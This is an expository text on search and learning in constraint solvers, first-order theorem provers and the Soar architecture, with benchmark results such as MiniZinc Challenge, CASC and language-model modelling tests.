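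### With and without the modeller's advice

A person can tell a MiniZinc solver how to search by adding an annotation to the last line of the model:

```
solve :: int_search(hour, first_fail, indomain_min) satisfy;
```

This tells the solver to choose the variable with the fewest values left and try its smallest value first. PDDL's designers wanted to keep this kind of advice separate from the description of a domain's physics.

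The MiniZinc Challenge has a "fixed" category, in which solvers must follow the annotation, and a "free" category, in which they may ignore it. Each solver attempts 100 problem instances, and MiniZinc (2026) awards points for solving them, for speed and for the quality of solutions. These are the medals from the 2026 results published by MiniZinc (2026):

| Medal | Fixed: annotation followed | Free: annotation optional |
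|---|---|---|
| Gold | CP-SAT | CP-SAT |
| Silver | Pumpkin | PicatSAT |
| Bronze | Choco-solver, with clause learning | Pumpkin |

The order in the free category is the same as in the fixed one, except that PicatSAT takes second place. PicatSAT translates the problem into clauses for a SAT solver, which chooses variables by its own method and makes little use of the modeller's advice. Its silver medal shows that a solver can do very well without that advice. The medals don't show whether the advice helped the other solvers, because they rank solvers against each other rather than comparing each solver's results with and without it. They also leave out some strong programs, such as the commercial integer-programming solver Gurobi, which the organisers entered themselves and was not eligible for prizes.

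All three medallists in the fixed category combine propagation with clause learning. CP-SAT also won in 2022, but silver and bronze went to SICStus Prolog and JaCoP, which are constraint solvers of the older kind (MiniZinc, 2022). Clause learning is therefore useful even when a person has chosen the search order.

Some of the modeller's help remains whichever category a solver enters. Six of the 20 models in the 2026 challenge contain redundant or symmetry-breaking constraints. Most of them also use global constraints, which make explicit the structure that a solver would otherwise have to find among many smaller constraints.

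### Freuder's aim

In 1997, Eugene Freuder described the ideal of constraint programming as "the user states the problem, the computer solves it". Solvers can fall far short of this ideal. In Langford's problem, a user who writes the pairwise inequalities has stated the problem correctly, but waits nearly half an hour for an answer that takes three minutes with another correct model. Although the solver's code is general, the user needs to know something about how it works to write a fast model.

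One approach is to have a program choose the encoding. In the language Essence, a user can ask directly for a set, a function or a partition, such as a partition of parcels into loads. *Conjure Documentation, Release 2.3.0* (2019) explains how the program Conjure turns such a specification into one or more concrete models. These models cover a whole class of problems, so Conjure does not have to run again for new data. Another program, Savile Row, prepares the resulting model for a constraint or SAT solver, as *Composable Constraint Models for Permutation Enumeration* (2023) describes.

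Essence also avoids some symmetries at the start. The loads in a partition have no order, so the user never has to number them. If Conjure numbers them in the concrete model, it can add a constraint to break the resulting symmetry, because the partition in the original specification implies that the numbers are interchangeable. Programs that look for symmetries in a finished formula have to detect this from the formula itself.

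When models are generated automatically, the user doesn't have to write them by hand, but one still has to be chosen. *Towards Portfolios of Streamlined Constraint Models* (2020) notes that one Essence specification can typically produce many models, that their speeds can differ significantly, and that the best one can depend on the data. Conjure can choose using general rules, or somebody can test the candidates on sample problems.

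### Language models as modellers

Language models can start from an ordinary description of a problem, without even an Essence specification. Michailidis, Tsouros and Guns (2025), in *DCP-Bench-Open*, tested this on 164 problems. With one attempt per problem, the best language model correctly solved 57.3% in MiniZinc and 75% using OR-Tools from Python. The researchers suggest the gap arises partly because language models were trained on far more Python than MiniZinc.

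GPT-5.1 with CPMpy had the best result, 91%. It wrote ten constraint models for each problem, and a program ran them all and selected one that gave the most common answer. GPT-5.1 then reviewed that model up to ten times. Of the 15 remaining failures, 13 were models that ran but gave a wrong solution or none. These are worse for a user than a crash, because the solver worked correctly on a model that misstated the problem.

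New data caused further errors. For 23 of the problems, Michailidis and colleagues had several sets of data and showed the language models only one. With one attempt per problem, GPT-5.1 wrote constraint models that solved the visible case for 18 problems, but only 14 of these also solved all the hidden cases. Some language models had apparently built details of the example, such as the length of a list, into the constraints. The resulting constraint models can't be reused by changing the data file, and such reuse is one of the main reasons to write a constraint model.

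*CP-Agent* (2025) reports correct solutions to all 101 problems in an earlier version of this benchmark, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a program that could run each constraint model and revise it using the solver's output. The researchers first clarified some ambiguous problem descriptions, so the perfect score does not show how the system handles descriptions that users write. Some of the benchmark's reference models were also too strict, for example because they contained symmetry-breaking constraints, and Michailidis and colleagues later corrected them.

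Language models do less well without a solver. *ConstraintBench* (2026) tested six of them on solving 200 optimisation tasks directly. The best model satisfied all the constraints in 65.0% of the tasks, and none found a valid and optimal solution in more than 30.5%. The tasks differ from those in the modelling benchmarks, so the percentages are not directly comparable, but they suggest that it is still worth leaving the search to a solver.

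These results don't show that language models choose fast encodings. In most of their experiments, Michailidis and colleagues used small problems and gave each constraint model ten seconds to run. A constraint model with pairwise inequalities could pass as easily as one with all-different, and the difference in speed would appear only on larger problems.

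## First-order theorem provers: saturation and strategy schedules

The dispatcher needs a first-order theorem prover to prove that the truck can deliver every parcel, however many there are. A person writes axioms and a conjecture. The prover negates the conjecture, turns everything into clauses, and derives consequences until it reaches the empty clause. Reaching it shows that the axioms and the negated conjecture can't all be true, so the conjecture follows from the axioms.

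### A proof about every parcel

Suppose every parcel is at some place, the truck can reach every place, and any parcel at a place the truck can reach is deliverable. The conjecture is that every parcel is deliverable. Its negation states that some parcel is not, and the prover calls this parcel *c*. It also invents a function *loc* for the place where each parcel is. The whole proof takes four steps:

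| | Clause | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ¬parcel(x) ∨ at(x, loc(x)) | axiom |
| 2 | reach(y) | axiom |
| 3 | ¬at(x, y) ∨ ¬reach(y) ∨ deliverable(x) | axiom |
| 4 | parcel(c) | negated conjecture |
| 5 | ¬deliverable(c) | negated conjecture |
| 6 | ¬at(c, y) ∨ ¬reach(y) | 3 and 5 |
| 7 | ¬at(c, y) | 6 and 2 |
| 8 | ¬parcel(c) | 7 and 1 |
| 9 | empty clause | 8 and 4 |

Each step is a resolution, as in a SAT solver, except that the prover may first substitute terms for variables to make two literals match. Finding the substitution is called unification. For example, at(x, loc(x)) and at(c, y) become identical when x is c and y is loc(c). Alan Robinson, who introduced this form of resolution in 1965, always used the most general substitution, so one step covers every special case. A prover can't replace the variables with all possible objects, as planners do, because the terms c, loc(c), loc(loc(c))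 and so on never end.

Equality needs its own rule, superposition, which uses an equation to replace one term with an equal one, again after unification. From x + 0 = x and p(a + y), it derives p(a) by taking y to be 0.

### Orderings and completeness

A prover that used x + 0 = x in both directions could turn a into a + 0, then into (a + 0) + 0, and never stop. Superposition therefore ranks terms by a fixed ordering, often based mainly on the number of symbols, and replaces larger terms with smaller ones. Some equations, such as x + y = y + x, have no larger side, so the prover has to compare the two sides each time it applies them.

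The ordering also restricts resolution to the largest literal in each clause, unless the prover's settings select a negative literal instead. This prevents many inferences that would lead to the same proof by another route.

Leo Bachmair and Harald Ganzinger proved in the early 1990s that superposition is still refutationally complete with these restrictions. If the clauses contradict each other, the prover eventually derives the empty clause, provided that it doesn't postpone any necessary inference forever. It doesn't necessarily derive everything that follows from the clauses. For instance, p(a) ∨ q(b) follows from p(a), but resolution cannot derive it from p(a) alone.

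If the conjecture does not follow from the axioms, the search may run forever, since first-order logic is only semi-decidable. Sometimes the prover runs out of new clauses. This proves that there is no contradiction only if the prover's settings are complete, meaning that the search would eventually find a contradiction if one existed. The prover Vampire has many incomplete settings. *Regularization in Spider-Style Strategy Discovery and Schedule Construction* (Bártek, Chvalovský and Suda, 2024) explains that Vampire reports "unknown" when it runs out of clauses under one of these.

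### The given-clause loop

Most provers of this kind keep two sets of clauses. The active clauses have already been combined with one another, and the passive ones are waiting. All the clauses start as passive, and the prover repeats these steps:

1. Choose a passive clause, the "given clause".
2. Simplify it using the active clauses, and discard it if it is redundant.
3. Make it active, and apply the inference rules to it and the other active clauses.
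4. Add the new clauses to the passive set.

The loop stops when the empty clause appears or the passive set is empty. This process is called saturation.

A clause is redundant if smaller or more general clauses imply it. If the prover has p(x), it can delete p(a) ∨ q(b). If it has x + 0 = x, it can replace p(b + 0) with p(b). Deleting redundant clauses doesn't affect completeness, and without these deletions the clause sets would soon become unmanageable.

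*Efficient Neural Clause-Selection Reinforcement* (Suda, 2025) calls the choice in step 1 "arguably the most important choice point". Provers traditionally choose by weight, roughly the number of symbols in a clause, and by age, neither of which depends on the goal. Light clauses are quick to process and closer to the empty clause. But a prover that always took the lightest clause might never reach a heavy one that the proof needs, so provers regularly take the oldest clause instead. With an age-weight ratio of 1:4, a prover takes one clause by age for every four by weight.

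### How weakly the goal steers the search

Take four axioms:

```
p(a)        p(x) → p(f(x))
q(a)        q(x) → q(f(x))
```

The goal is p(f(f(a))). A prover that reasons forward from the axioms derives p(f(a)) and q(f(a)), then p(f(f(a))) and q(f(f(a))). It can keep deriving q-facts for as long as it runs, although none of them helps prove the goal. The q-facts have the same ages and weights as the corresponding p-facts, so the usual selection rule gives them the same priority.

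Reasoning backward from the negated goal, ¬p(f(f(a))), takes three steps and doesn't involve q. The rule for p gives ¬p(f(a)), then ¬p(a), which contradicts p(a).

The ordering can decide which of these happens. In the rule for p, p(f(x)) is larger than p(x), so ordered resolution can resolve only on the literal p(f(x)) and has to work backward. With the same goal but settings that select the negative literal ¬p(x), the prover has to work forward and also produces the q-facts.

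Larry Wos and colleagues proposed the "set of support" strategy as a direct remedy in 1965. The prover starts with a set containing only the negated goal. Every inference must use at least one clause from this set, and its result joins the set. The prover therefore never combines two axioms, so no q-facts appear. The strategy is complete for ordinary resolution if the axioms are consistent.

Combining the set-of-support strategy with an ordering can destroy completeness. Suppose the axioms are r(f(f(a))) and r(f(x)) → r(x), and the goal is r(a). The larger literal in the rule is r(f(x)), so the ordering allows only forward reasoning from r(f(f(a))). But that would combine two axioms, which the set of support forbids. With no inference left, the prover stops without a proof, although the goal follows in two steps.

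The set-of-support strategy can also be inefficient with equations. For example, the axioms of group theory imply that the inverse of the inverse of x is x. An ordinary superposition prover can derive this equation early and use it to shorten many later clauses. A prover using set of support can't derive it from the axioms alone.

Many provers therefore give preference to clauses related to the goal. E, a prover by Stephan Schulz, can give clauses a lower weight if they share symbols with the conjecture. Another method, from the equational prover Twee, gives terms in the goal short new names, so clauses containing them count as small. Chvalovský, Suda and Urban (2026), in *Teaching Vampire New Tricks*, found that the strongest single strategy from their tuning program used Twee's method. That strategy solved 9,265 of 15,500 test problems, against 8,574 for Vampire's default strategy, although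 the two also differed in other settings.

Premise selection discards axioms before the search begins. SInE, a method by Kryštof Hoder and Andrei Voronkov, starts with the symbols in the goal and keeps each axiom whose rarest symbol is among them. It then adds the symbols of those axioms and repeats. Suppose the example had twenty predicates like q, each with its own fact and rule. The symbols f and a would each occur in 21 axioms but each predicate in only two, so the rarest symbol in every axiom would be its predicate. SInE would keep the two axioms about p and discard the other forty.

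This method is also incomplete, because it may discard an axiom that the proof needs. Chvalovský and colleagues selected five strategies to complement each other. The only one with SInE solved the fewest problems, 5,936, but the three strategies chosen before it had missed 243 of these.

The choice of axioms matters a great deal in large libraries. In one evaluation that Chvalovský and colleagues cite, provers with learned guidance proved about 75% of the theorems in a large mathematical library when given only the lemmas needed for the human proofs, and about 60% when given all the earlier material.

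### Eight days on the Robbins problem

In the 1930s, Herbert Robbins asked whether three equations are enough to define Boolean algebra. Two of them state that + is commutative and associative, and the third is

n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x

Herbert Robbins, Alfred Tarski and others failed to settle whether Robbins's equations for + and n, which in ordinary logic are "or" and "not", are enough to define Boolean algebra. In October 1996, EQP, an equational prover that William McCune had written at Argonne National Laboratory, proved that they are, after about eight days on a single processor.

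EQP had commutativity and associativity built into its unification, so it could match a + b with b + a without a separate inference. Steve Winker had also made the goal easier by proving that an algebra satisfying Robbins's equations is Boolean if it contains two elements that satisfy a simple further equation, such as C + D = C. The program only had to show that such elements exist. McCune tried several settings, including limits on the size of equations, before one search succeeded.

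The proof answered a question that had been open for sixty years, using inference rules that contained nothing about Boolean algebra. But the choice of intermediate goal and settings depended heavily on people who knew the problem.

### Many short attempts

Few problems need so much time. Since the late 1990s, provers have usually made many short attempts with different strategies, each a complete setting of the prover's options. In 1997, the prover Gandalf won a division of CASC, the field's annual competition, by running several strategies in turn. *The Vampire Diary* (2025) counts more than 200 options in Vampire and says the prover behaves so chaotically that even experts often guess wrong about which options will suit a problem.

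Voronkov's program Spider searches for strategies and has helped build Vampire's schedules since 2010. Bártek and colleagues reconstructed its method and applied it to 7,866 problems from TPTP ("Thousands of Problems for Theorem Provers"), the field's standard library. Their program picks a problem that no strategy has solved yet and tries random strategies until one succeeds. It then changes that strategy's options one at a time to solve the problem faster, and runs the improved strategy on the whole library.

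After 20 days on 120 processor cores, the program had 1,096 strategies, which together solved 6,796 problems, though many solved few individually. The default strategy solved 4,264 in about two minutes per problem. A schedule built from the new strategies could solve 6,449 in the same time, and one built only from those found in the first two hours could solve 5,403.

The reason for using short attempts is that some strategy in the collection solved 94% of the 6,796 problems within about a second. Nobody knows in advance which strategy that will be, but two minutes is enough to try over a hundred. A single strategy usually gains little from extra time, because each new active clause has to be combined with all the earlier ones. If the search has filled its sets with useless clauses, a fresh start with other options is often a better use of the next second. (Running times that vary this widely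 also occur in SAT and constraint solving.)

The program builds a schedule by repeatedly adding the strategy and time slice that solve the most new problems per second. If one strategy solves 300 problems in one second and another solves 400 in two, the program adds the first, because it solves 300 per second and the other only 200. For the next choice, it counts only the problems still unsolved. It can also lengthen a slice already in the schedule, counting only the added time when it calculates the rate.

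This simple procedure built a two-minute schedule in less than a minute. An exact optimiser took over 16 hours, and its schedule solved 45 more of the problems used to build it but only 8.5 more unseen problems. Both figures are scaled to the size of the full library.

E's developers have also generated strategies automatically, for example with genetic algorithms, and E chooses a schedule based on features of the problem. TPTP's *Entrants' System Descriptions* reports that another prover, iProver, uses a schedule built from heuristics learned on sample problems. iProver also recognises groups, rings and lattices and adjusts its options for them. It still accepts any first-order problem, but its options now encode knowledge about particular branches of algebra.

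### Overfitting to the problem library

A schedule might do well on a test because its strategies complement each other in general, or because somebody found each strategy by solving one of the test problems. To measure the difference, Bártek and colleagues built schedules on 80% of the library and tested them on the other 20%. They excluded every strategy that the program had found by working on a test problem. The table gives averages over 50 random splits for schedules of about 32 seconds, scaled to all 7,866 problems.

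| How the program scores a slice | Problems used to build the schedule | Unseen problems |
|---|---|---|
| New problems ÷ time | 5,986 | 5,616 |
| (New problems)^1.7 ÷ time | 5,905 | 5,704 |

The second formula favours longer slices that solve many problems together, so it is less likely to include a strategy just because it solves one problem very quickly. The schedule solves 81 fewer problems from the set used to build it and 88 more unseen ones, which reduces the gap between the columns from 370 to 201.

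Part of the remaining overfitting is to chance variation in the recorded times. According to those times, one schedule should have solved 6,789 problems, but Vampire solved 6,612 when it ran the schedule. It missed 178 of the expected problems, and 121 of these were expected to be solved right at the end of a time slice. The program that built the schedule had favoured measurements that happened to be unusually fast, and many of the problems took longer when the researchers measured them again.

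Bártek and colleagues warned that CASC needs many unseen problems each year to avoid becoming mainly a test of "memorization", since one schedule could cover nearly all the solvable problems within the time allowed. Sutcliffe (2026) explains in *Proceedings of the 13th IJCAR ATP System Competition (CASC-J13)* that, as a precaution, the new version of TPTP appears only after the competition has started, and the selection favours new problems until they make up half of each category or run out. The organisers also shuffle the formulas and reverse some equations, so a prover can't benefit from the order in which the library lists them.

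### The competitions of 2025 and 2026

In 2025, Vampire 5.0 became the first prover to win all eight divisions of CASC, according to *The Vampire theorem prover dominates all eight categories at the world championship* (2025), an announcement by CIIRC CTU, the Prague institute where Martin Suda prepares Vampire's schedules. The main first-order division had 500 problems. The table shows results for some of the provers, calculated from the official scores published by TPTP. The last three provers listed ran outside the competition for comparison.

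| Prover | All 500 | 43 new problems | 457 older problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vampire 5.0 | 455 | 33 (77%) | 422 (92%) |
| iProver 3.9.3 | 367 | 20 (47%) | 347 (76%) |
| E 3.3.0 | 364 | 16 (37%) | 348 (76%) |
| Vampire 4.9 | 466 | 30 (70%) | 436 (95%) |
| CSI_Enigma 1.0.6 | 402 | 30 (70%) | 372 (81%) |
| Prover9, 2009 version | 119 | 8 (19%) | 111 (24%) |

E came second, ahead of iProver, although it solved three fewer problems. The ranking counts only problems with an acceptable proof, and iProver produced acceptable proofs for 278. Vampire 4.9, the previous year's winner, solved 11 more problems than its successor.

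All these provers did worse on the new problems, as we would expect from overfitting. But the old version of Prover9 also did worse, and nobody can have tuned it to problems that appeared after 2009, so the new problems may simply be harder. There were also too few new problems to measure the effect well, and none in the division for problems consisting only of equations.

Vampire's lead was much smaller in some divisions. It solved 263 of 300 equational problems, and Twee solved 258. On 1,000 problems from Sledgehammer, which sends proof tasks from the proof assistant Isabelle to automatic provers, Vampire 5.0 solved 434 and E solved 429. E solved 36 that no other prover did, so an Isabelle user has good reason to run both.

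The 2026 competition, held on 27 July, had 23 provers and only four divisions. Vampire won all four, according to its developers' announcements in FORSYTE's *Vampire & VaLeaDate successfully participated in the CASC competition at FLoC2026* (2026) and TU Wien Informatics' *World Champions in Trustworthy Software & AI* (2026).

### Learning which clause to choose

A program can also learn to choose the given clause. Suda trained a small neural network to replace age and weight in Vampire, and the prover solved 20% more unseen TPTP problems than it had with its starting strategy.

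The network processes all the clauses of the problem, including the negated conjecture. It then scores each new clause using its parents, the inference rule that produced it and the terms it contains, and Vampire selects the clause with the best score. For training, Vampire attempts many problems and records which clauses were waiting at each selection and which of them appeared in the proof. The training program adjusts the network so that the useful clauses score better, and the cycle repeats.

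Chvalovský and colleagues repeated this on four collections, three of them exported from proof assistants, with about 12 seconds per problem:

| Collection | Problems | Default | Learned selection | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPTP (also used for training) | 15,500 | 8,511 | 10,864 | 27.6% |
| Mizar, unseen | 5,000 | 1,543 | 3,101 | 101.0% |
| Isabelle, unseen | 5,000 | 2,178 | 2,715 | 24.7% |
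| Coq, unseen | 5,000 | 399 | 772 | 93.5% |

They also removed the ordering restrictions, which normally produces far too many clauses. Without them, Vampire solved 40.4% of the TPTP problems with ordinary clause selection and 61.3% with learned selection, compared with 55.3% for its default strategy. With both the orderings and learned selection, it solved 70.3%. Good clause selection can therefore make up for less restrictive rules, but the restrictions are still useful.

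The gain is smaller when the prover already has a good schedule. In simulated schedules for TPTP, adding strategies with learned selection raised the total number of problems solved by 4.1%. At about 12 seconds, the share solved rose from 67.8% to 76.1%, a relative gain of 12.2% that a proof assistant user is more likely to notice. The networks and the strategies both came from the same TPTP problems, so the gain on new problems could be smaller.

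Networks trained on one collection generally made Vampire perform worse than its default on the others. The one exception was a network trained on TPTP, which helped with Mizar problems, but TPTP contains 1,840 problems from Mizar. When the researchers removed these and trained again, the advantage disappeared. They suspect that the networks mostly learn to handle each collection's encoding, since Mizar and Isabelle problems, for example, represent types differently. A single network trained on all four collections for 17 days achieved between 95.3% and 101.4% of the specialised network's score on each.

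## Soar: subgoals for every impasse and learning from them

Soar, which John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom began developing in 1982, treats a difficult choice as another problem to search. It can then store the answer as a new rule to avoid repeating the search. Planners, SAT solvers and theorem provers instead make their next choice with a fixed routine based on, for example, a relaxed plan, an activity score or an age-weight ratio. They can't stop to work on the choice itself if the routine guides the search badly.

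Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom (1987) trace Soar back through GPS to the Logic Theorist. They wanted a single architecture that could handle any task from routine to open-ended, use any problem-solving method, and learn about every part of its own performance. GPS already set up subgoals, but it chose its operators from a table that a person had written. Soar can search for the right choice using everything in the program.

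### Rules, preferences and decisions

The standard example is the eight puzzle, in which eight numbered tiles slide in a frame with one empty cell:

```
start      goal
2 8 3      1 2 3
1 6 4      8   4
7   5      7 6 5
```

Each arrangement of the tiles is a state, and an operator slides a neighbouring tile into the empty cell. Soar keeps the current state in working memory as small facts, such as which cell a tile occupies. Its long-term knowledge consists of production rules of the form "if these facts are in working memory, add those". Rules never delete or change a fact.

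Some rules propose operators. Others add preferences, which mark an operator as acceptable, rejected, best or worst, or rank it as better than, worse than or as good as another. A fixed, task-independent decision procedure interprets these preferences.

Each decision cycle has two phases. In the elaboration phase, every rule whose conditions match fires, and the facts it adds may allow further rules to fire. When no more rules can fire, the decision procedure chooses among the operators that are acceptable and not rejected. It selects the one preferred to all the others, or picks at random among the leading candidates if the preferences mark them as equally good. The 1987 version chose states and problem spaces (sets of states and operators) in the same way.

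At the start of the puzzle, tile 6 can move down, tile 5 left or tile 7 right. One rule marks a move as best if it puts a tile where it belongs, so Soar moves tile 6. Now four tiles can move. A second rule marks moving tile 6 back as worst, but Soar has no preference among the other three moves, so it reaches an impasse.

Both of these rules are optional. Seven others define the puzzle, and with those alone Soar will search without direction until it finds a solution.

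### A subgoal for every impasse

An impasse occurs when the decision procedure can't settle on a change. *SOAR* distinguishes four types:

| Impasse | What has happened | Usual response in the subgoal |
|---|---|---|
| Tie | Several candidates remain and no preference separates them | Compare them, for example by trying each |
| Conflict | Preferences contradict each other: A is better than B, and B better than A | Look for a reason to reject one |
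| No change | Nothing new happens, for example because no rule carries out the selected operator | Carry out the operator in smaller steps, or find a state where it applies |
| Rejection | Rules have rejected the current choice and no candidates remain | Reject the choice that led here |

In later versions, rules select only operators, and constraint failure replaces rejection in the list of impasses. A constraint failure occurs, for instance, when one rule requires an operator that another prohibits.

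Soar opens a subgoal for every impasse, a property called universal subgoaling. Each subgoal has its own states and operators, and Soar can use all of its rules there. If another impasse arises within a subgoal, Soar opens a new subgoal below it. A programmer doesn't have to specify when to create or drop a goal. As soon as a new preference settles the original decision, Soar removes the subgoal and everything below it. For example, if two moves tie and Soar tries the first and rejects it, Soar selects the second without trying it.

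Soar has 52 default rules for deciding what to do in a subgoal, and they apply to any task. In a tie, they propose evaluating each candidate. If no other rule can do that directly, Soar applies the candidate to a copy of the situation and evaluates the result. If the evaluations don't separate the candidates, another default rule marks them as equally good. Without such rules, Soar can fall into an endless series of impasses. Its ability to reason about its own choices therefore depends partly on general rules that people wrote in advance.

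### Weak methods from small pieces of knowledge

General methods such as hill climbing and means-ends analysis usually have their own code, and somebody has to choose the right one for each problem. *A Universal Weak Method* (Laird and Newell, 1983) proposed a single program organisation that can behave like each of them, depending on the information it is given about the task.

Hill climbing requires only a way to score states and a rule that prefers the operator leading to a better score. When the moves tie, the default rules try each one, the scores produce preferences, and Soar takes the best move. This behaviour is hill climbing, although no part of the program is a hill-climbing procedure. If Soar can recognise only the goal and can't score other states, the same arrangement produces depth-first search. If an opponent makes every other move, it produces minimax, the basic method of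 chess programs. The rule that prefers to put a tile in its place adds a simple form of means-ends analysis.

Laird and colleagues list about thirty methods that versions of Soar had used, a few of them on only one task. I think this supports their claim that the methods often differ by only a rule or two. Soar's developers still had to write the parts the methods share, such as trying a move and backing up from a failure, once, in the architecture and the default rules.

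A person must also describe each task. For the eight puzzle, this means choosing how to represent the board and writing rules that propose moves, carry them out and recognise success. The same rules work for different starting and target arrangements because they take both from the goal's description. A new domain needs its own rules, much as it needs a new PDDL file for a planner. The person must also supply any scoring method that suits the domain. Laird and colleagues acknowledged that Soar could not yet acquire a task from outside or create its own representation.

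### What Soar learns from a tie

Chunking turns the result of a subgoal into a rule. *Chunking in Soar* (Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell, 1985) presented it as a general learning mechanism because it can learn from every kind of impasse.

If Soar starts the puzzle without the rule that marks some moves as best, the three possible first moves tie. In the subgoal, it tries each move and scores it 1 if a tile enters its proper cell, −1 if a tile leaves its proper cell, and 0 otherwise. Moving tile 6 down scores 1, while moving tile 5 or 7 scores −1. Soar therefore adds preferences for moving tile 6, which resolve the tie.

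To learn from the evaluation of tile 6, Soar works backwards through its record of the rules that fired:

1. The score of 1 came from a rule that found the tile in the cell where the goal places it.
2. The tile was in that cell because another rule had moved it there from a neighbouring cell.
3. That rule depended on the tile being next to the empty cell, which was already true before the subgoal opened.

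Soar keeps only the facts that existed before the subgoal, then replaces the particular tile and cells with variables. This produces a new rule, called a chunk, which gives a move a score of 1 if it puts a tile into the empty cell and the goal has that tile in that cell. The chunk does not include the number 6, because no rule depended on it, or the other tiles, because their positions did not affect the score.

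Soar forms a second chunk from the tie itself. This rule directly creates a preference for a move that puts a tile in place over one that takes a tile out of place. When a similar choice comes up again, the rule fires in the elaboration phase, so no impasse occurs and Soar doesn't need to try the moves.

Like chunking, a SAT solver's conflict analysis works backwards through reasons, but the clause it learns follows from the formula and so can never exclude a solution. A chunk is only as reliable as the reasoning in the subgoal. In the eight puzzle, for example, a correctly placed tile sometimes has to move away temporarily, but the scores count against such a move, and the chunks preserve that mistake.

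### Transfer in the eight puzzle

Without learning, Soar examined 20 states to solve one eight-puzzle problem. With chunking on, it examined 15, because rules it learned early in the attempt helped later on. On a second attempt at the same problem, it examined 10. When it first learned on a different arrangement instead, it examined 16 on the original problem. These are single examples, but they show that a chunk can be useful outside the situation that produced it.

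How far the learning transfers depends on how the problem is encoded. Richard Korf had shown how to solve the eight puzzle with a table of 35 move sequences, each of which puts one more tile in place without permanently disturbing the earlier ones. Soar could learn the whole table as 112 rules. It would have needed 170 if no rule had served more than one sequence.

That encoding described the board as a grid of tile numbers. Soar could identify the tiles next to the empty cell only by reading their numbers and absolute positions, so those details ended up in the chunks. A better encoding explicitly recorded which cells were neighbours and where each tile belonged, and included a test for partial progress towards the goal. With it, Soar needed only 61 rules, and a rule learned while placing tile 3 could also place tile 5 by rotating the same movements.

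### R1-Soar

R1 was an expert system that Digital Equipment Corporation used to configure computers. In 1984 it had 3,300 rules and a database of more than 7,000 components. R1-Soar reproduced about 16% of R1 in its first version and 25% in an extended one. R1-Soar's builders wanted to know whether a general problem solver could do an expert system's work, and whether it could learn some of the expertise that people had written into R1.

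The first version started with 232 rules, which described the task but gave no specific advice about what to try first. The builders then added advice by hand. The table shows how many decision cycles Soar needed for one small configuration task:

| Rules of advice added by hand | No learning | While learning | Same task again | Rules learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,731 | 485 | 7 | 59 |
| 2 | 243 | 111 | 7 | 14 |
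| 10 | 150 | 90 | 7 | 12 |

Soar needed far less search with chunking, even on its first attempt. But two hand-written rules reduced search more than the 59 chunks it learned during that attempt, since chunks tend to be more specific. The figure of 7 is for an exact repeat of the task.

The extended version is a better test of transfer because it processed 15 different orders. Without learning, they took 1,583 decisions. The first pass with learning took 1,361, a saving of 14%, mostly from rules learned earlier within the same order. Repeating all 15 orders took 812 decisions, and after another learning pass the total fell to 261. Most of the improvement therefore came from remembering orders it had already processed. Transfer between orders was small, and it was sometimes harmful because a few chunks were too general and sent the search in the wrong direction.

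### Fewer steps, more time

A decision can take longer after learning. In every cycle, Soar has to find all the ways its rules match working memory, and a single learned rule can make this very slow.

Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom (1990), in *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness*, compared eight tasks before and after chunking. They counted the actions that rules carried out and measured the matching time per action. Five of the tasks show the range:

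| Task | Rules learned | Reduction in actions | Increase in time per action | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syllogisms | 10 | 11.6 times | 1.1 times | 10.3 |
| Water jugs | 11 | 9.1 times | 1.8 times | 5.2 |
| Eight puzzle | 11 | 6.5 times | 6.7 times | 0.99 |
| Two queens | 3 | 5.2 times | 17 times | 0.32 |
| Magic square | 5 | 6.6 times | 25 times | 0.25 |

An overall value below 1 means that Soar became slower. In the magic square, five learned rules made it four times slower, although it took far fewer steps. In the eight puzzle, it also saved many steps but ran no faster. Tambe and colleagues found only four such cases among several dozen Soar tasks, but nobody could guarantee in advance that a new task would not be another.

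The cause is that chunking can move search from the problem space, where knowledge can guide it, into the matcher that tests the rules. The matcher cannot use that knowledge and has to find every possible match. Suppose Soar finds a delivery route of ten roads by following good advice at each junction, and chunking produces a rule with one condition for each road. If three roads lead onward from each town, the matcher produces 3 partial matches for the first condition, 9 for the second and 59,049 for the tenth.

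This branching occurs when an attribute has several values, as when one town connects to three others. Having many conditions also slows matching, but this had less effect in the eight tasks. Putting the conditions in a better order made the slow tasks two to three times faster per action. However, finding the best order could take an hour for one rule, and no ordering removes the difficulty in general, because matching such rules is NP-hard.

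### What to keep and what to forbid

Kim and Rosenbloom, in *A Transformational Analysis of Expensive Chunks*, define the utility problem as "run time after learning being greater than run time before learning". Steven Minton had studied it in planning. He showed in 1985 that a planner can slow down as it accumulates ready-made sequences of actions, and in 1988 he proposed a measure of whether a learned rule is worth keeping:

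utility = average saving × frequency of use − average cost of testing

Suppose a rule saves ten seconds whenever it applies, but it applies in only one test out of a hundred and each test takes 0.2 seconds. The rule saves an average of 0.1 seconds per test, less than the test takes, so the program should discard it. Minton's system, part of the planner PRODIGY, used the example that had produced a rule to estimate how much time the rule would save. It then measured on further problems how long the rule took to test and how often it applied, and deleted rules whose utility was negative. This method depends on later problems resembling earlier ones.

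Tambe and colleagues wanted a guarantee that didn't depend on such statistics. They restricted the language to one value per attribute, which rules out the representations that cause branching. The matcher then has no alternatives to try, and the work of matching a chunk grows only in proportion to the chunk's length. The restriction makes more work for the person describing the task. A depot can no longer have twenty values under "parcel", so each parcel needs its own attribute, such as "parcel-1" or "parcel-2". A rule learned about parcel-1 then does not apply to parcel-2.

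Rules that are too general need a different remedy. Chunking originally left out the conditions behind preferences, on the assumption that preferences affect only the speed of a search, not the correctness of its result. But suppose a rule creates a preference for the mountain road only in dry weather, and Soar chooses that road in a subgoal because of this preference. The chunk omits the weather condition, so Soar will also recommend the road in snow. Later versions of Soar can include the relevant preferences and their conditions in the chunk. This makes the chunk more specific and can also reduce the computation needed to match it.

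The current procedure, explanation-based chunking, also examines which values the reasoning depended on. The 1987 version replaced only the names of objects with variables and kept every other constant. The current procedure can generalise a constant too, if any other value would have led to the same result.

### More memories, and language models

Soar initially kept all its long-term knowledge in rules. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (2022) lists reinforcement learning, semantic and episodic memory, and a spatial visual system among the later additions. Semantic memory stores facts and episodic memory stores past experiences, so Soar can look up either when its rules are not enough. Reinforcement learning adjusts numerical preferences for operators according to the rewards that follow, so Soar can also improve its choices when it has no model for trying out actions in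 a subgoal.

*From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) still describes the cycle of impasse, subgoal and chunk as Soar's characteristic mechanism, and compares it with the control loops of programs built around language models.

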